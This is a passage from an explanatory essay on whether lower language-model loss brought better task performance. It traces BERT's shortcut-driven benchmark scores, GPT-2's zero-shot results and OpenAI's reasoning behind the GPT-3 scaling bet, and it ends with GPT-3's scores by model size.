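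Devlin and colleagues called these results mixed. They attributed this to the earlier studies' method of keeping the language model fixed and feeding its output into another system, whereas fine-tuning can make fuller use of a large network for a task. Another reason may be that prediction improved so little. Perplexity fell from 39.7 to 37.5, a change of 0.06 nats, which is a tenth of the range covered by the six BERT models. At 14 points per nat, that would add 0.8 points on MNLI, close to the 0.5 that Peters and colleagues observed. Results on their other three tasks still give little support for a general link between better prediction and better task performance.

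*Deep contextualized word representations* (2018), an earlier paper on the two-layer model, reports that in some cases further training on text from a task's subject area greatly lowered perplexity and improved performance on the task. This suggests that loss on relevant text matters more than loss on text in general.

### Shortcuts in the test data

All of this evidence depends on the assumption that a higher test score reflects more of the ability the test is named after. Two studies in 2019 showed that BERT could score well without relying on that ability.

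*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) examined a test in which a model must choose the assumption that makes an argument work. In one example, the argument is that Google is not a harmful monopoly because people can choose not to use it. The choices are that other search engines don't redirect to Google, which supports the argument, and that they all do, which undermines it. BERT's best run scored 77 percent, compared with 80 percent for untrained people.

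When Niven and Kao removed the arguments and showed BERT only the two assumptions, it still scored up to 71 percent, even though the question makes no sense without an argument. It could do this because the wording of the assumptions hinted at the answer. For instance, when only one of the two contained "not", that one was correct 61 percent of the time. The researchers then added a copy of each question with the claim negated and the correct answer switched, so that such clues pointed to right and wrong answers equally often. BERT's best score fell to 53 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. They concluded that BERT had "learned nothing about argument comprehension".

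The second study concerned MNLI itself. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen suspected that models answer "implies" whenever the second sentence reuses words from the first. They wrote questions on which this shortcut fails and on which guessing would score 50 percent. They then tested a 12-layer BERT that scored 84 percent on MNLI.

| Shortcut | First sentence | Second sentence, which doesn't follow | BERT's accuracy when the shortcut fails |
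|---|---|---|---|
| All the words appear in the first sentence | The doctors visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctors. | 16% |
| The words appear there in an unbroken run | The senator near the lawyer danced. | The lawyer danced. | 4% |
| The words form a complete clause there | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. | The actor slept. | 16% |

People recruited online scored 76 percent on a sample of the new questions, and linguists scored 97 percent. The online recruits did equally well whether the shortcuts gave the right or the wrong answer, so they were probably not relying on them.

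The labelled examples seem to be largely at fault. MNLI's training set had 2,158 examples in which word overlap gave the right answer and only 261 in which it gave the wrong one. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples like those in the new test, BERT's accuracy on that test rose to nearly 100 percent. Its results were less consistent on types of sentence left out of the added examples, so it had not fully learned the general rule. Other research had found that the same BERT model was good at subject-verb agreement, which suggests that it had learned to tell subjects from objects in pretraining, but the MNLI examples did little to train it to use this ability.

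The extra examples raised BERT's score on the original MNLI test only from 84.1 to 84.4 percent, so a model that confused the doctors with the lawyer scored almost as well as one that did not. Some of the rise in MNLI scores from 77.9 to 86.6 percent across the six BERT sizes may therefore reflect better use of shortcuts. McCoy and colleagues tested only one size, so their study can't show whether models with lower loss rely on shortcuts less.

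### What the labelled examples contributed

Fine-tuning scores also reflect both what a network learned from predicting text and what it learned from human labels. Comparing GPT-1 with an otherwise identical network that had no pretraining helps separate the two. The table shows the four tasks scored by percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Labelled examples | Guessing | Labels only | Pretraining and labels |
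|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (inference) | 392,000 | 33% | 75.7% | 81.8% |
| QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) | 108,000 | 50% | 71.2% | 88.1% |
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 67,000 | 50% | 84.0% | 91.3% |
| RTE (inference, small dataset) | 2,500 | 50% | 53.8% | 56.0% |

On MNLI, GPT-1 beat guessing by 48 points, and training on the labelled examples alone accounted for 42 of them. Pretraining contributed much more on QNLI. On a test of how similar two sentences are in meaning, which had 5,700 labelled examples, pretraining raised the correlation with people's ratings from 0.31 to 0.82. On RTE, however, GPT-1 remained close to guessing even with pretraining.

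The labels can't explain why one BERT model did better than another, because all six trained on the same labels. But each model learned from them what the task was and which answers to choose from. To use such a model for a new task, a company would have had to collect thousands of labelled examples and train a separate copy of the model on them.

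## Tasks without task training: the GPT-2 results of 2019

If a model can do a task straight after pretraining, nobody has to collect labelled examples for it. In February 2019, Radford and colleagues reported how well OpenAI's GPT-2 did tasks without further training. They argued that a model with the lowest possible loss would have to do well at any task found in its text. GPT-2's loss was well above that minimum, so its scores showed what an imperfect predictor could do.

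### Four models trained on the same text

Radford and colleagues trained four transformers, with reported sizes of 117, 345, 762 and 1,542 million parameters, and called the largest GPT-2. OpenAI later said that some of these counts were wrong, and *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives 124, 355 and 774 million for the three smaller models. The smallest had the same design as GPT-1, and the second smallest was about as large as the largest BERT.

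The researchers trained all four models on WebText, a collection of about 8 million web pages. They left out Wikipedia because many tests draw on it, and they filtered out non-English pages.

### Turning a task into text

A language model continues text, so testing it on a task means writing an input that the answer would naturally follow. To get a summary, Radford and colleagues put "TL;DR:" after a news article. People online often write this abbreviation of "too long; didn't read" before a short summary. GPT-2 then generated 100 tokens, choosing at random between the two most probable tokens at each step, and the researchers kept the first three sentences. Removing "TL;DR:" lowered the average score from 21.40 to 15.03.

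For translation, the input contained several pairs in the form "english sentence = french sentence", followed by a new English sentence and an equals sign. The researchers used the first sentence GPT-2 generated as the translation. For trivia questions, they began the input with sample questions and short answers so that the model would produce short answers too.

Radford and colleagues called all of these tests zero-shot because the model's parameters didn't change. Brown and colleagues later pointed out that the term is ambiguous when the input contains worked examples, and by their definitions the translation and trivia tests were few-shot.

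Some tests did not require the model to generate text. For Winograd's sentence about the councilmen and the demonstrators, a researcher can replace "they" with each group in turn and see which version the model assigns a higher probability.

### Results

The table groups the main results by how well GPT-2 did. Where it gives two figures, the first is for the smallest of the four models and the second for the largest.

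| Outcome | Test | Result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement on tests close to prediction | LAMBADA: predict the last word of a passage | Perplexity 35.13 → 8.63; accuracy 45.99% → 63.24% | Earlier records: 99.8 and 59.23%; people: over 95% |
| | Children's Book Test: choose the missing noun from ten | 87.65% → 93.30% | People: 96% |
| Real but partial success | CoQA: answer questions about a passage | 55 F1 | People: 89 |
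| | Winograd schemas: work out what a pronoun refers to | 70.70% | Guessing: 50%; people: over 92% |
| Close to a trivial method | Summaries of news articles | 21.40 ROUGE | Three random sentences: 20.98; best system: 32.75 |
| | Natural Questions: answer trivia from memory | 4.1% | Most common answer to each type of question: 1.0%; systems that search documents: 30–50% |
| | English to French | 5 BLEU | Word-by-word substitution: slightly higher |

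GPT-2's most impressive result was probably on CoQA, a test whose questions form a conversation about a passage, so "Why?" may make sense only in light of the previous answer. Answers are graded by F1 score, which measures how many words they share with answers written by people. GPT-2 did at least as well as three of four comparison systems that had trained on more than 127,000 questions and answers. *CoQA* (2018), which introduced the test, reports an F1 score of 65.4 for the best system at the time. By early 2019, a system based on BERT was close to the human score.

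Radford and colleagues found that GPT-2 often relied on simple shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the passage. The scoring could also be too strict. When asked whether the runners in the 2008 Olympic torch relay had climbed any mountains, GPT-2 correctly answered "Everest", but this shared no words with the human answers, three of which were "yes".

The Winograd score is less certain because the test has only 273 questions. GPT-2 got 193 right, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. Radford and colleagues recommended reading *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (2018), a critique of the test by Trichelair, Emami and colleagues. Trichelair's group later added GPT-2 models to their experiments.

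A model can answer some of the questions by word association. In "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators", the word "predators" is enough to suggest lions. Trichelair and colleagues put 13.5 percent of the questions in this category. On these, the 774-million-parameter model was 91.9 percent accurate, compared with 65.7 percent on the rest.

They also swapped the two names in 131 questions, which reversed the correct answer but left the reasoning the same. The 774-million-parameter model's accuracy on these questions fell from 67.9 to 61.8 percent, and the smallest model's fell from 59.5 to 52.7 percent, close to guessing. After the swap, the larger model still led by only 12 questions, which could be chance. Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, used a stricter score based on pairs of matching sentences and found that, without training on the task, popular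 language models did no better than guessing.

GPT-2's summaries looked like summaries but got details wrong, such as how many cars were in a crash. They were also scored with ROUGE, which measures how many words and word sequences a summary shares with one written by a person. Copying the first three sentences of the article scored 31.55, about ten points more than GPT-2.

On the trivia questions, the smallest model did no better than giving the most common answer to each type of question. GPT-2 answered 5.3 times as many correctly, but still only 4.1 percent. Alec Radford, the paper's lead author, got 17 out of 100 on the same test. GPT-2's probabilities gave some indication of which answers were correct. Among the 1 percent of questions where it was most confident, it got 63.1 percent right, though it still made basic errors, such as naming California as the largest US state by area.

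GPT-2 translated better from French into English than from English into French. Into English it scored 11.5 BLEU, which beat several systems that had learned to translate without paired sentences, though the best of those scored 33.5. Radford and colleagues were surprised that it could translate at all, because their filter had left only about 10 megabytes of French in the training data, roughly 500 times less than such systems normally used. GPT-2 wrote English far better than it read French. For example, where a French sentence said that a free hernia operation would allow a man to work again, GPT-2 wrote that "the operation gratuity he had been promised would not allow him to travel".

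Copying from the training text explains little of these results. Radford and colleagues searched WebText for eight-word sequences that also appeared in the tests. When they excluded every LAMBADA passage with any overlap, accuracy fell only from 63.2 to 62.9 percent. They estimated that overlap added at most one point to the CoQA score.

### LAMBADA and pretraining loss

LAMBADA seems to give the clearest support for the premise that lower loss brings better task performance, because perplexity and accuracy improved together at every step. The task is to predict the last word of a passage from a novel. In one passage, a woman explains how to click the shutter, and the final sentence, about a man who throws away his cigarette, ends "and took the ___", where the missing word is "camera". In *The LAMBADA dataset* (2016), Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues kept only passages whose last word people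 could guess from the whole passage but not from the last sentence alone. None of the language models they tested reached 1 percent accuracy.

However, LAMBADA perplexity and accuracy both measure how well a model predicts the same last words, so it would be surprising if only one improved greatly. The perplexity of 8.63 corresponds to a loss of 2.16 nats on these words, but the scaling bet depends on a link between task scores and the loss on general text.

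The two kinds of loss can move in opposite directions. Paperno and colleagues compared an LSTM with an n-gram model that favoured words already used in the passage. The LSTM had a much lower perplexity on ordinary passages from the same novels (149 against 270) but a far higher one on LAMBADA (5,357 against 768). Favouring repeated words helps on LAMBADA because the answer appears earlier in more than 80 percent of the passages. This is an extreme case, because Paperno and colleagues had removed every passage whose answer any of four simpler language models could easily predict.

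The GPT-2 models with lower general loss also had lower loss on LAMBADA. The documentation for nanoGPT, a program for training such models, gives the loss of all four on OpenWebText, a public imitation of WebText.

| Parameters, as first published | Loss on OpenWebText | Loss on LAMBADA | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 3.12 | 3.56 | 45.99% |
| 345 million | 2.84 | 2.75 | 55.48% |
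| 762 million | 2.67 | 2.39 | 60.12% |
| 1,542 million | 2.54 | 2.16 | 63.24% |

From the smallest model to the largest, loss fell by 1.40 nats on LAMBADA but by only 0.58 on OpenWebText. A straight line fitted to the second and fourth columns gives about 30 points of accuracy per nat of general loss and accounts for 99 percent of the variation. This fit is encouraging but weak evidence of a linear relationship, because almost any smooth curve looks straight when it has only four points. The 2019 paper plots WebText perplexity and task scores against model size in separate graphs, but does not plot task scores against loss.

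Accuracy on LAMBADA also depends on how researchers use the model's predictions. GPT-2 at first scored 52.66 percent, because many of its guesses could have continued the sentence but not ended it. Radford and colleagues then stopped it from choosing very common words such as "the", which raised its score to 63.24 percent. This added more than 10 points without changing the model, compared with the 17 points gained by making the model 13 times larger.

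The link between general loss and ability is less reliable when models come from different developers. Thomas (2026), in *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, describes training models that had a lower test loss than OpenAI's smallest GPT-2 but were worse at following instructions after fine-tuning. Thomas suspected this was because OpenAI had trained on much more data. This is one person's experiment, but it shows that the table above might look less orderly if it included other developers' models.

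### What four training runs can show

Radford and colleagues reported one training run for each size, so their results don't show how much the scores would vary between runs. Repeating the largest run would have been fairly expensive. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, estimated that it cost about $43,000 in 2019. By January 2026, Karpathy could train a model with a higher average score than the largest GPT-2 on 22 tests for about $73.

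Four runs are enough to establish large and consistent changes. Perplexity fell with every increase in model size on LAMBADA, on the two Wikipedia datasets with word-level results, and on news text, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Smaller differences are harder to interpret, such as the drop in accuracy on common nouns in the Children's Book Test from 93.45 percent for the second-largest model to 93.30 percent for the largest.

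Radford and colleagues wrote in the paper's abstract that greater capacity improves performance "in a log-linear fashion across tasks", which means that each doubling in size adds about the same number of points. LAMBADA accuracy doesn't quite fit this, because the gain per doubling fell from about 6.1 points between the two smallest models to 4.1 and then 3.1 over the next two steps up in size. They acknowledged that their results were much noisier than those of an earlier study of how performance changes with scale.

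"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" does not fit a formula relating task scores to loss. As with the six BERT models, size and loss changed together, so we can't tell from the experiment which of the two improved the scores.

Without a formula, the results left a lot of room for disagreement about the next model. On Natural Questions, making the model 13 times larger raised the score from about 0.8 to 4.1 percent. Another thirteenfold increase would bring the score to 22 percent if it multiplied the score by the same factor, but to only 7 percent if it added the same number of points. That difference might have determined whether a developer paid for the larger model.

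### The researchers' own assessment

Radford and colleagues called GPT-2's results suggestive as research but wrote that its zero-shot performance was "still far from use-able" for practical applications. They added that there were undoubtedly many practical tasks on which it would do no better than chance.

At the same time, they thought that the models' limited size explained much of the failure. They noted that language models begin to beat trivial methods on question answering and translation only when they have enough capacity. They took the gain on Natural Questions as a sign that lack of capacity had been a major cause of neural networks' poor results on such questions. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the announcement of GPT-2, OpenAI hypothesised that performance should increase further with more compute and data, because these tasks are a subset of language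 modelling.

These two judgements are compatible, since one is about how high the scores were and the other is about their trend. The evidence for the second was weaker, though, because all four models had trained on the same text. Adding capacity clearly helped, but the experiment could not show whether adding data would have helped more. For translation into French, a few gigabytes of French text might have helped more than another billion parameters.

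People's ratings of GPT-2's writing gave less reason to expect large gains from size. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from three of the models. OpenAI reported average scores of 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the largest. It described the last increase as marginal and gave it as a reason for releasing the largest model. But credible text can be false, so these ratings don't show whether the models were levelling off at answering questions.

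GPT-2 was useful for some things by the end of 2019. Solaiman and colleagues list tools that corrected grammar, suggested the next words of a story or completed lines of code. One of them, Deep TabNine, was trained on about two million code files, so its usefulness did not come from general text alone. Users of most of these tools could ignore a bad suggestion. In its documentation for the model, quoted in Hugging Face's *GPT-2 XL*, OpenAI wrote that it did not support uses that required the text to be true.

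In 2019, a reader could fairly conclude that learning to predict text also teaches a model parts of many tasks, and that larger models had usually learned more. The results did not show how large a model would have to be to translate well or answer most trivia questions. In May 2020, Brown and colleagues, who included five of GPT-2's six authors, wrote that the approach still achieved results "far inferior to fine-tuning" and needed substantial improvement to be practical. They had nevertheless trained a model more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2, which scored 81.5 on CoQA without worked examples.

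## Which parts of the bet rested on evidence and which on conviction

GPT-3 had about 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2. By early 2020, OpenAI's researchers had good evidence that a model that large would predict text better, and some evidence that it would score higher on tests. They had almost no evidence about whether the scores would be high enough to matter, or whether anyone would pay for the model.

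### The four premises in early 2020

| Premise | What researchers had measured | How far GPT-3 went beyond it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss keeps falling with scale | Loss of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters | 117 times the parameters and about 260 times the compute | Strong |
| Lower loss brings better task performance | Scores of BERT, Meena and GPT-2 models of several sizes | A further fall in loss about as large as the GPT-2 models had covered | Moderate |
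| It brings enough of an improvement at an affordable scale | A few scores at each size, with no formula | The whole distance from GPT-2's scores to useful ones | Very weak |
| That performance is useful | Small tools built on GPT-2, mostly for suggesting text | A general model that customers would pay for | Very weak |

The Kaplan laws were strong evidence that loss would keep falling, but GPT-3 came close to their limits. According to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop-days. That is within a factor of ten of the amount of compute at which Kaplan and colleagues estimated their formulas would begin to contradict each other.

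Other companies had already trained models larger than any in the Kaplan study. Nvidia's had 8 billion parameters, Google's T5 had 11 billion and Microsoft's Turing-NLG had 17 billion. Brown and colleagues wrote that each increase in size had improved the quality of generated text, performance on tasks, or both.

They also quote critics who drew the opposite conclusion. Turing-NLG was twice the size of Nvidia's model but only 1.5 points more accurate on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict a passage's last word. The critics argued that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". This 1.5-point gain fits the GPT-2 results, in which each doubling in size added fewer points than the one before. Gwern, who wrote *The Scaling Hypothesis*, had also suspected that the curves were starting to bend and that models much above 100 billion parameters might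 be hard to justify.

The evidence that lower loss brings better task performance came from families of similar models. The Kaplan law predicts a loss of 1.76 nats for GPT-3's compute, about 0.5 nats lower than for a model of GPT-2's size. Loss had fallen by a similar amount, 0.58 nats, across the four GPT-2 models, though on different text. It was therefore reasonable to expect task scores to keep rising with GPT-3.

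Brown and colleagues called it only "plausible" that learning from examples in the input would improve as strongly as loss as models grew. They reasoned that this kind of learning involves absorbing many skills into a model's parameters, so a model with more parameters should be better at it, but they cited no measurements to support this argument. They trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, partly to test whether task scores would follow a smooth trend as loss did. They also acknowledged that the lower loss might come only from "modeling spurious details" of the training text.

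Nobody could say how much improvement to expect. The trivia results on Natural Questions were consistent with a model 117 times larger than GPT-2 scoring about 10 percent, if increasing model size kept adding points at the same rate, or about 90 percent, if it kept multiplying the score.

There was just as little evidence of usefulness, because GPT-2's writing and coding aids were far from a general model that customers would pay for.

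### The weak and strong scaling hypotheses

Two philosophers have drawn a similar line between what researchers could test and what they hoped for. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, distinguish two claims:

- The weak scaling hypothesis is that a model's loss on unseen data falls as a power law in the compute used to train it.
- The strong scaling hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as the loss falls.

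A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. The weak hypothesis is clearly falsifiable, because the Kaplan law would have failed if GPT-3's loss on similar text had been 2.1 nats instead of about 1.76.

The strong hypothesis doesn't specify which abilities will emerge or when, so no single result can contradict it. If GPT-3 had been unable to add, a supporter could have replied that addition would appear in a larger model. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin want researchers to name the abilities they expect before training a model. They add that even these predictions would be hard to check, because we lack good tests of cognitive abilities in AI systems. BERT's score on the argument test, for example, came largely from clues in the wording.

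They consider the weak hypothesis uninteresting by itself, since people care about loss only because they believe it is connected to ability. Researchers connect the two through what Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call the compression hypothesis, essentially Mahoney and Hutter's argument about compressing text.

Their verdict on the strong hypothesis depends on how they define it. They follow Schaeffer and colleagues in calling an ability emergent only if it appears both suddenly and unpredictably, and a claim that something unpredictable will happen is bound to be hard to test. The more modest claim that average scores on a fixed set of tests rise as loss falls is falsifiable, and Brown and colleagues could test it with their eight models. But nobody had published a forecast of the model size at which a particular ability would appear, so GPT-3 could not confirm or refute one.

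*The Scaling Hypothesis* uses the same terms differently. The strong version is that simply enlarging a suitable network will produce ever more sophisticated behaviour. The weak version, which Gwern attributes to DeepMind, is that researchers must first invent the right algorithm for each part of intelligence and can then scale it up.

### What OpenAI's leaders said before GPT-3

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made the boldest claim on record in a March 2019 lecture, when he said that if a machine like GPT-2 had enough data and computing power to predict the next word perfectly, that would be equivalent to understanding. *The Next Word* (Seabrook, 2019), a *New Yorker* article, reports the lecture and a conversation that summer in which Sutskever explained that he had used "understanding" informally. He said that a system that predicts the next word well enough ought to understand,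 and that one that doesn't predict it well enough will have an incomplete understanding.

No imperfect model can refute this form of the strong hypothesis, because any failure may only show that the model did not yet predict well enough. Sutskever also made a simpler forecast for GPT-2's approach, whose results he compared to alchemy: "Give it the compute, give it the data, and it will do amazing things".

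Seabrook also consulted sceptics. The psychologist Steven Pinker objected that a speaker starts with an idea and finds words to express it, whereas GPT-2 produced only a stream of words that sounded like English. David Ferrucci, who led the development of IBM's quiz-playing system Watson, did not expect these techniques alone to produce machine understanding, and was betting on combining them with systems that contain explicit knowledge. Both questioned whether better prediction would bring the abilities people cared about at any scale.

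Others doubted that scaling would be worth the cost. *Inside big tech's quest for human-level A.I.* (Kahn, 2020), published in *Fortune* that January, reported that few researchers outside OpenAI agreed with its emphasis on size. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had said in July 2019 that larger models kept solving "seemingly impossible tasks". Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asked of OpenAI's approach, "Have these guys never heard of the law of diminishing returns?"

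Recht was right about loss, as the Kaplan laws confirmed the same month. But the laws can't show whether gains in a model's value diminish in the same way, and neither Recht nor Altman had a measurement of that. The psychologist Gary Marcus told Kahn there was no evidence that larger networks would suddenly show human-like skills such as commonsense reasoning, which was a fair description of the published evidence as of January 2020.

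OpenAI's employees also disagreed widely about when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most things a person can, would arrive. They voted on the question every year, mostly for fun. Hao (2020), in *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI’s Bid to Save the World*, reported that half of them thought AGI likely within 15 years. The vote was not about language models in particular.

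### What they remembered afterwards

Dario Amodei, who was OpenAI's research director in 2019 and now runs Anthropic, has described his reasoning in more detail, but only in interviews given after GPT-3 had succeeded. In Patel's *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough* (2023), he says that his view formed between 2014 and 2017. While working on speech recognition at Baidu, he saw consistent improvement when he added layers, trained for longer and used more data. He first assumed this was peculiar to speech, but then saw the same pattern in robotics and in OpenAI's system for playing the video game Dota.

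Amodei says GPT-1 convinced him about language. He already thought that predicting text would require solving the problems in that text. After seeing the fine-tuning results, he felt that a model trained to predict text was "halfway to everywhere". But GPT-1 was a single model, so its results couldn't show how performance would change with size.

Amodei also wrote an internal memo called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". As he describes it in Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), he argued that clever new methods matter much less than seven basic factors: the amount of compute, the amount of data, the quality and breadth of the data, training length, an objective that can keep scaling, and two related to numerical stability. The memo covered AI in general, including game playing and robotics. From his description, it was a rule about what to invest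 in, and he mentions no forecast of what a language model of a given size would do.

In the same interview, Amodei says that when he first saw the scaling results in 2019 he "wasn't sure" and put the odds at about 50 percent. He remembers claiming then that success was much more likely than anyone else thought. In 2023 he had told Patel that while he was working on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the loss was highly predictable but specific abilities, such as arithmetic and coding, were very hard to predict. He compared this to the weather, where averages are easier to forecast than a particular day. He also said there had been "no guarantee" that predicting the next word would bring the other abilities people wanted.

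Amodei said that if scaling ever stopped working, he would suspect that the loss gives too little weight to rare but essential tokens, for example in programming. For the same reason, a skill such as carrying a digit barely affects the average loss.

Jared Kaplan co-wrote both the scaling-law paper and the GPT-3 paper. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" left open whether lower loss goes with better task performance. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" asserted four months later that it does, when the researchers had GPT-3's results to support the claim.

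Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, has spoken most openly about the usefulness of GPT-3. In 2025 he told the podcast Cheeky Pint that OpenAI already had the model when it began looking for a product, which it needed to keep raising money. The team listed about a hundred ideas. A medical product, for instance, would have meant hiring doctors and selling to hospitals, and would have tied a general technology to one industry. The team instead decided to sell access through an API, a connection that lets other companies' software use the model, and let customers find uses for it.

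Brockman said the project "felt totally doomed". One colleague could not imagine anyone paying for the model's output, and Brockman thought the colleague might be right. Brockman had given a similar account to another podcast two years earlier. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that a company is supposed to start with a problem, "not a technology in search of the solution".

OpenAI announced the API on 11 June 2020, two weeks after the GPT-3 paper. Fortune (2020) quoted Brockman saying that customers would need no expertise in machine learning. After the launch, he told Deloitte that GPT-3 was the first of these big networks to be "economically useful". By his account, then, no earlier model had shown that people would pay for this kind of ability.

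### Was it a reasonable bet at modest odds?

Someone can sensibly make a bet that will probably fail if the possible gain is large enough. Let C be the cost of training GPT-3, V the value of success and p the probability of success. The bet pays on average if

p × V > C, or equivalently p > C / V.

*The Scaling Hypothesis* estimates the cost of training at about $5 million in 2020.

| Value if it succeeds | Probability needed to break even |
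|---|---|
| $10 million | 50% |
| $50 million | 10% |
| $500 million | 1% |

The last row shows a return of 100 times the cost, the most that OpenAI would let its first investors earn, according to Kahn. Anyone who shared Amodei's 50 percent odds could have justified the training run for a gain of little more than $10 million.

The real cost was higher, because $5 million doesn't include salaries or earlier experiments. If the whole project cost $20 million, the break-even probability in the last row would rise to 4 percent. That is still low, and $20 million is small next to the $1 billion Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019.

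A test on this scale also helps a company decide what to build next. Suppose a company thinks a $100 million model has a 20 percent chance of success and would be worth $300 million if it succeeded. Building it straight away would lose $40 million on average. Now suppose a $5 million model would reveal in advance whether the larger one will succeed. If the company builds the small model first and continues only if the result is good, it gains an average of 0.2 × $200 million − $5 million, or $35 million. These figures are invented, and no real test is so reliable, but they show why increasing the size in stages can make sense even when the final goal is unlikely to be reached.

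The seven smaller models in OpenAI's GPT-3 study also took relatively little compute, together about a seventh as much as the largest. All eight models trained on 300 billion tokens, so compute was roughly proportional to size.

The expected-value argument justifies too much. OpenAI's leaders hoped to build AGI, and Kahn called its value to a company impossible to overestimate. If the value V is large enough, any probability above zero justifies almost any expense, and the same calculation would support many projects that deserve no money. The probability therefore has to come from evidence. The evidence that GPT-3's loss would fall and its scores would improve made a probability of 1 percent or even 10 percent easy to defend, but there was much less evidence for a figure like 90 percent.

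Conviction may still explain why OpenAI made the bet and richer companies did not. According to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Google Brain and DeepMind had the hardware, money and people to train a model like GPT-3, but did not believe in scaling as Sutskever and Amodei did. The essay quotes Sutskever as saying that once enough data and compute were available, the missing piece was "conviction". But he was talking about labelled data, so he probably meant neural networks' earlier breakthrough in tasks such as image recognition. That experience would have been a reason for optimism about language models, but it did not include measurements of them.

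### Hindsight and failed bets

Later accounts probably make the outcome sound more predictable than it was. Two years after GPT-3, Gwern recalled in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that the usual first reaction was to call the paper disappointing and the training a colossal waste. Within about six months, researchers were saying they had predicted the result all along.

The participants' memories may have shifted too. In 2019, Sutskever made a conditional claim about what would follow if a model predicted text well enough. After GPT-3, he presented it as a finding, telling the podcast Clearer Thinking that the "real insight" of GPT-3 was that getting very good at guessing the next word brings many other abilities as a byproduct. Amodei told Patel that he wrote his memo in 2017, when GPT-1 "had just come out", but OpenAI published GPT-1 in 2018.

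Survivorship bias is harder to correct for. Suppose 20 groups each make a different expensive bet on AI, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 88 percent. Interviewers will ask the founders of a successful group how they knew their bet would work, and the founders can truthfully answer that they believed in their approach. Few people will interview the groups that failed, though they may have believed just as strongly.

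OpenAI made more than one such bet. Tech Brew's *On OpenAI’s 5th birthday, we chatted with co-founder Greg Brockman* (2020) reports that the company's original technical plan, written in November 2015, put solving reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) ahead of solving unsupervised learning (which includes predicting text). Brockman told Cheeky Pint that the company first noticed the benefits of scale in its Dota project, where doubling the number of processor cores seemed to double performance week after week.

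Robotics had similar support. OpenAI trained a robotic hand that could unscramble a Rubik's cube, and Amodei saw the same scaling patterns there as in speech, within the limits of the available data. By 2021 OpenAI had closed its robotics team and moved its effort to language models. Data for language models was easier to find and progress was faster, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Revives OpenAI’s Robotics Ambitions in Hiring Push*.

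## GPT-3 as the first large test of the link

In May 2020, Brown and colleagues reported the loss and task scores of eight models, ranging from 125 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. All eight had nearly the same design and trained on the same mixture of text. About 60 percent of it came from a filtered version of the web scrape Common Crawl, 22 percent from an enlarged version of GPT-2's training text, and the rest from books and Wikipedia. Because the text was the same, differences between the models' scores should come mainly from their size and the lower loss that came with larger size.

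The researchers tested each model with no worked examples in the input (zero-shot), with one (one-shot), and with as many as would fit into 2,048 tokens (few-shot).

Loss kept falling much as the Kaplan laws predicted over two more orders of magnitude in compute, with at most a slight departure from the trend. On the Penn Treebank, whose text predates the modern internet, GPT-3 had a perplexity of 20.5, compared with 35.8 for GPT-2.

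That left the worry that the lower loss came only from learning "spurious details" of the training text. A model that learned the standard footers of thousands of websites, for example, would predict unseen pages from those sites better but would be no better at trivia or translation. Brown and colleagues answered that lower loss had brought "consistent performance gains across a broad spectrum of natural language tasks".

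The appendix by Brown and colleagues lists every score for every model and largely supports this. In the few-shot tests, GPT-3 never scored lower than the next largest model, which had 13 billion parameters, and tied with it on only two. If the fall in loss had been irrelevant to the tasks, many scores should have gone down. The zero-shot results are less consistent. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, accuracy fell from 66.2 percent for the 13-billion-parameter model to 60.5 percent for GPT-3.

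### Three patterns in the scores

The gains varied greatly from task to task. The table gives scores in percent by number of parameters, in millions (M) or billions (B). LAMBADA is zero-shot and the other tests are few-shot. All scores except the addition scores are rounded to whole numbers.

| Test | 125M | 350M | 760M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Smooth gains** | | | | | | | | |
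| TriviaQA (trivia from memory) | 7 | 16 | 27 | 32 | 42 | 52 | 58 | 71 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage, F1) | 31 | 52 | 63 | 67 | 73 | 77 | 80 | 85 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 43 | 54 | 60 | 64 | 67 | 70 | 73 | 76 |
| **Late jumps** | | | | | | | | |
| Two-digit addition | 2.0 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 55.5 | 100.0 |
| Three-digit addition | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 8.4 | 80.4 |
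| **Little or no gain** | | | | | | | | |
| ANLI, round 1 (inference; guessing gives 33) | 32 | 33 | 31 | 33 | 34 | 33 | 33 | 37 |
| ANLI, round 3 (guessing gives 33) | 35 | 34 | 35 | 36 | 33 | 34 | 35 | 40 |
| WiC (word meaning; guessing gives 50) | 50 | 55 | 53 | 53 | 52 | 53 | 51 | 55 |
| **Average of the eight rows** | 25 | 31 | 34 | 36 | 39 | 42 | 49 | 68 |

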